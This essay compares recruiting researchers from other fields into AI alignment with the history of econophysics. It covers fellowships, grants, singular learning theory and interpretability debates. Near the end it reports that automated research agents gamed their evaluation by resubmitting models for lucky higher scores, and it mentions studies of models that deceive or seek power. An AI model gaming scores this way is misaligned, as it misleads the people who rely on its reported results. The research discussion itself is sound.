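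For 2024, PIBBSS lists twelve fellows, one of them a journalist. Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to studying the insides of language models. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a professor at Toronto, took up a mathematical theory of learning, and Agustín Martínez Suñé got a postdoctoral offer. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and one judged a paper better than about 70 per cent of the work in its area. This is a respectable record, but the organisers reported it themselves, and there is no comparison with similar researchers who didn't take part. PrincInt's *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* advertises a further programme in Cape Town from November 2026. It lists Anthropic, Oxford and Harvard among the places past fellows have gone, but gives no numbers.

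MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, is much larger. MATS says it has trained 446 fellows in four years and that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, about a third of the 106 people in the published breakdown had a paper at a leading conference, though people who are doing well are more likely to answer such surveys. In 2024 MATS reported that three alumni said they worked on making AI more capable instead, two of them on training Anthropic's models.

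However, MATS mostly isn't looking for people from distant fields. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the summer 2026 selection gave applicants to the empirical track a score of

$$0.5\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

where $R$, $T$ and $S$ are their research, technical and soft skills. The multiplier $m$ is 1 if their experience is directly relevant to the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. Two applicants who get 80 for everything end up with 80 and 64. Mathematical skill makes up only 7 per cent of the total. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places, so 16 points can easily decide the matter. This is a pivot penalty written into a formula. It may be a good guess about who will succeed in three months, but it will also screen out some of the people whose unusual experience is the reason to want them. Ryan Kidd, one of the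 directors of MATS, recalls hearing that a physics PhD and three years of running a student group don't qualify anyone for AI safety research. Kidd would like the field to become a "broader church".

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried paying established academics instead. It launched the Alignment Project in 2025, and says the agenda deliberately favoured areas the AI safety community underrates. The project drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the winners. They include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford also won funding, and want to make the end point of training follow a known probability distribution.

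It is too early to judge the research from these grants, which total £27 million. The announcement promised another round in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. This matters because the grants made it easy for people to try alignment but gave them less reason to stay. Professors who keep their posts can return to their old subjects when the money runs out, and their next promotion still depends on economists or physicists.

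### Two mathematical imports

The theory Liokumovich worked on is singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed long before anyone applied it to alignment. It starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's parameters can give almost the same behaviour. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings near a trained network whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks as

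$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is called the local learning coefficient. Suppose there are two parameters and the error is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the error is just $w_1^2$, the second parameter makes no difference, the good settings form a strip of width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is one half. In ordinary statistical models every parameter adds one half. Neural networks have a great deal of redundancy, so $\lambda$ is a better measure of how complicated a solution is than the number of parameters.

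Watanabe showed that with $n$ training examples, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the average error. Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 5, while an accurate one has an error of 0.08 and a $\lambda$ of 50. The crude one wins until there are about 22,600 examples, and then the preference switches. If training works in a similar way, a network should learn in stages, and a researcher who tracks $\lambda$ might notice a new ability forming. Timaeus, a research group that MATS counts among its alumni's start-ups, has built a programme called developmental interpretability on this idea.

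The theorem assumes Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the error, so it doesn't directly apply. Zeeman's use of Thom's theorem to model the stock market had the same problem. But developmental interpretability researchers measure $\lambda$ in real networks during training, which Zeeman never did with his landscape. The idea is also known outside its original circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of models, treats it as one of six main approaches.

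The other import comes from complexity science. James Crutchfield, who helped overturn the main experiment on the edge of chaos, also helped develop computational mechanics, a theory of how much a system must remember to predict what comes next. In 2024 the neuroscientist Adam Shai, the physicist Paul Riechers and three colleagues applied it to a small language model trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps track of how likely each hidden state is, and according to the theory, these probabilities form a particular fractal when plotted for this process. The researchers calculated the fractal and found it in the network's internal activity. A specific shape is much harder to match by accident than a power law, but nobody knows how far the result extends to models trained on human language.

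PrincInt has advertised a postdoctoral position in Canada that covers renormalization group approaches to neural networks. The position may produce good work, since the physics of critical points has already helped engineers train very deep networks. But researchers hired for a method may choose problems to suit it, as physicists did with the minority game.

### Did safety researchers repeat earlier work?

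Alignment researchers have also faced the most familiar charge against econophysicists, over their work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) tells the history from the perspective of computational linguists, who had been examining language models since about 2016 and had a popular workshop from 2018. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image recognition, where it was a new direction. A year later Olah's group moved to language models, and many people from the alignment community followed. Until mid-2023 they mostly posted their results on forums and blogs. Some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up dangerous AI.

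The linguists then watched familiar methods come back under new names. One was probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to see whether it can predict, say, a word's grammatical role from a network's activity. In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Another method, activation patching, copies activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A leading guide credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it on neural networks in 2020.

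Stephen Casper of MIT made a similar case from inside the safety community in early 2023. Safety researchers wrote about "superposition" and "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, while a large literature going back to 2012 studied much the same problem under the name "entanglement". Casper had also often heard people advise beginners to start projects without reading much first.

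The developers of one technique replied that they knew the closest earlier work and thought theirs importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. Another reader pointed out that groups often study one idea under two names, sometimes to everyone's benefit, and asked for an older paper that had made the same points with similar experiments. That is a fair request, and such a paper exists for activation patching. But Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier work. Induction heads are parts of a model that work together to continue a pattern. For example, after "ABABA", one part finds an earlier A and another identifies what followed it. Linguists had described single components of this type, but not how they combine.

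The two communities have since moved closer together. Casper co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, and it appeared in a peer-reviewed machine learning journal. Saphra co-authored the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which traces sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating the concepts mixed together in a network, to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. The groups also test each other's claims. A Stanford paper found that simple methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders do, and a later paper countered that sparse autoencoders can outperform those methods. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a song by an adviser of the Stanford team, makes fun of both sides.

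Some of the old habits remain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still appear on the team's own site, with a request to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a Web of Science search in April 2025 found only 23 publications from 2024 that used the term "mechanistic interpretability". As with econophysics, a keyword search misses much of the relevant work, but 23 is still a small number for such a well-known subject.

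This reconciliation took a few years, whereas the physicists and sociologists who study networks still have not formed one field. Money and students probably explain part of the difference. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe linguists adopting the word "mechanistic" because funders and applicants wanted it. Economists had no comparable reason to call themselves econophysicists.

### Who writes with whom

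*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined a different division, between researchers on AI safety and those on AI ethics, who study harms such as bias in systems already in use. It covered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. Of the pairs with one researcher from each group, 16.9 per cent were linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the group labels were assigned at random.

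The gap between AI safety and AI ethics is real but less dramatic than in the headline. About half of the authors in the network had published work with keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure is still 53 per cent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the split between them.

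The study is weak evidence about whether alignment researchers read outside their field. It counts co-authors, not citations, and leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the early alignment work appeared. A count of citations between alignment and the rest of machine learning, like the counts made for economics, would be more useful to someone planning a migration.

### Advice, tested against the cases

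**The cases support pairing newcomers with insiders.** The best example is Gabaix's work with the Boston physicists, and another is the spruce budworm model, which Ludwig wrote with an ecologist. Galam's papers with Moscovici show that a famous partner isn't enough. Gabaix supplied a puzzle that economists already had, so a mentor may help most by explaining which result would change what other people do. But PIBBSS describes mentorship as a bottleneck, and has let a few fellows work alone when their plans were unusually good.

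**Recruiting programmes should require a search for earlier results.** A search prevents wasted work and long quarrels over credit, though it isn't necessary for success, since Barabási and Albert became famous without starting from Price. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a small piece of direct evidence from teams of AI agents that looked for ways to make models behave better. In a project on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, the agents closed 29.4 per cent of the gap to a perfect score with an initial literature review and 20.7 per cent without one, though each figure comes from a single run. The search also has to cover other fields' vocabulary, because someone who looks up only "superposition" will miss the papers on entanglement.

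**Problems with plentiful data are a good choice.** Plentiful data helped the work on stock prices, though it didn't make economists care about the cubic law. Alignment researchers have an advantage that economists never had, because they can run the same AI model a million times, change one part of it and run it again. The physicists' habit of running a noisy simulation for longer, which Shalizi criticised, often works here. But some of the most worrying failures, such as a model that deceives people only when it is likely to get away with it, may be too rare to produce much data, and somebody still has to study them.

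**Publishing where the host field reads** helped Gabaix and the physicists, but not Zeeman or Galam. In alignment, the sensible course is to post early on a forum, where criticism comes within days, and then submit to a machine learning conference, whose referees are more likely to recognise an old method.

**A model's proponents should say in advance what would refute it.** The theory of order splitting passed a test of this kind, whereas supporters of crash prediction could count slow declines as successes. Shai and Riechers's fractal is a good example of such a prediction. Someone using singular learning theory could predict, before looking, the point in training at which $\lambda$ should change. Chen and colleagues built this rule into their system by requiring each agent to write up its method, with references, and freezing the text before any results came in.

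The first of these five rules is the most important. Host fields mostly rejected models for leaving out what their researchers thought essential, and only the first rule deals with that directly. A newcomer who followed only the other four could still end up answering a question that nobody in the field has.

### The case for ignoring the insiders

*The Field of AI Alignment*, the essay that proposed recruiting physicists, conflicts with nearly all of this. It argues that alignment researchers have drifted from the problems that matter to ones they can make progress on. If so, a mentor will teach newcomers the same habit, referees will reward it, and the "plentiful data" will be about the wrong problems. The essay therefore recommends that the physicists form a mostly separate community.

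Some history supports this view. Rashevsky's *Bulletin* published the McCulloch-Pitts model when few biologists would have understood it, and mechanistic interpretability developed on forums and company websites. Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that following the literature can be limiting. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, taken from the dominant papers. When two further agents had to propose something more original, the resulting method did much better in a simulated audit for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

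But the same *Bulletin* also shielded Rashevsky from criticism that might have helped, and *Physica A* did much the same for econophysicists. A separate venue seems to help when it gives authors a few years to develop an unfinished idea, but to do harm when they never have to convince anyone outside it. Volterra's work on fish also shows that ignoring a field's assumptions is different from ignoring its facts.

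A reasonable compromise is to let some newcomers choose their own problem and method, without a mentor to talk them out of it, but to require a test that outsiders can check. The physicists could have their own community, as long as they regularly had to show people outside it a network behaving as their theory predicted.

### Where the analogy breaks

Economists had a shared theory, standard textbooks and a small set of journals that everyone wanted to publish in. Alignment researchers have none of these, and disagree even about which problems are central. This makes the field easier to enter but acceptance less informative. An economist who rejected a model of random exchange could say what was missing from it, whereas alignment researchers may welcome a new theory only because they have no established result for it to contradict. It is therefore better to judge a theory against the behaviour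 of actual AI models than by the opinion of alignment researchers.

Alignment researchers may also not have the decades that Stauffer was willing to wait for acceptance. In Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of UK AISI, said that alignment research was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". If powerful systems are only a few years away, a plan that begins with a second doctorate, like Harrison White's in sociology, is too slow for most people. In that case, short fellowships make more sense, as do grants to people whose skills apply almost immediately.

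The largest difference is that AI agents now do some of the research. Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average at about $4 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

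The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. But the result is strong enough to change whom a recruiter should look for, because a newcomer who plans to adjust training methods until a benchmark improves is competing with much cheaper agents.

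The agents need someone to measure the failure first. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans should choose or build the benchmarks, and warn that new or rare failures have none. People from other disciplines have relevant experience. Psychologists know how hard it is to measure a trait in someone who wants to make a good impression, economists study how people respond to being scored, and statisticians can tell a lucky run from a real improvement.

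Most of the physicists carried a known method from one field to another. That may become less valuable, because language models learn from the literature of both fields. So far, though, the agents have mostly followed the dominant papers on each failure, so a person who knows a better idea from elsewhere can still contribute.
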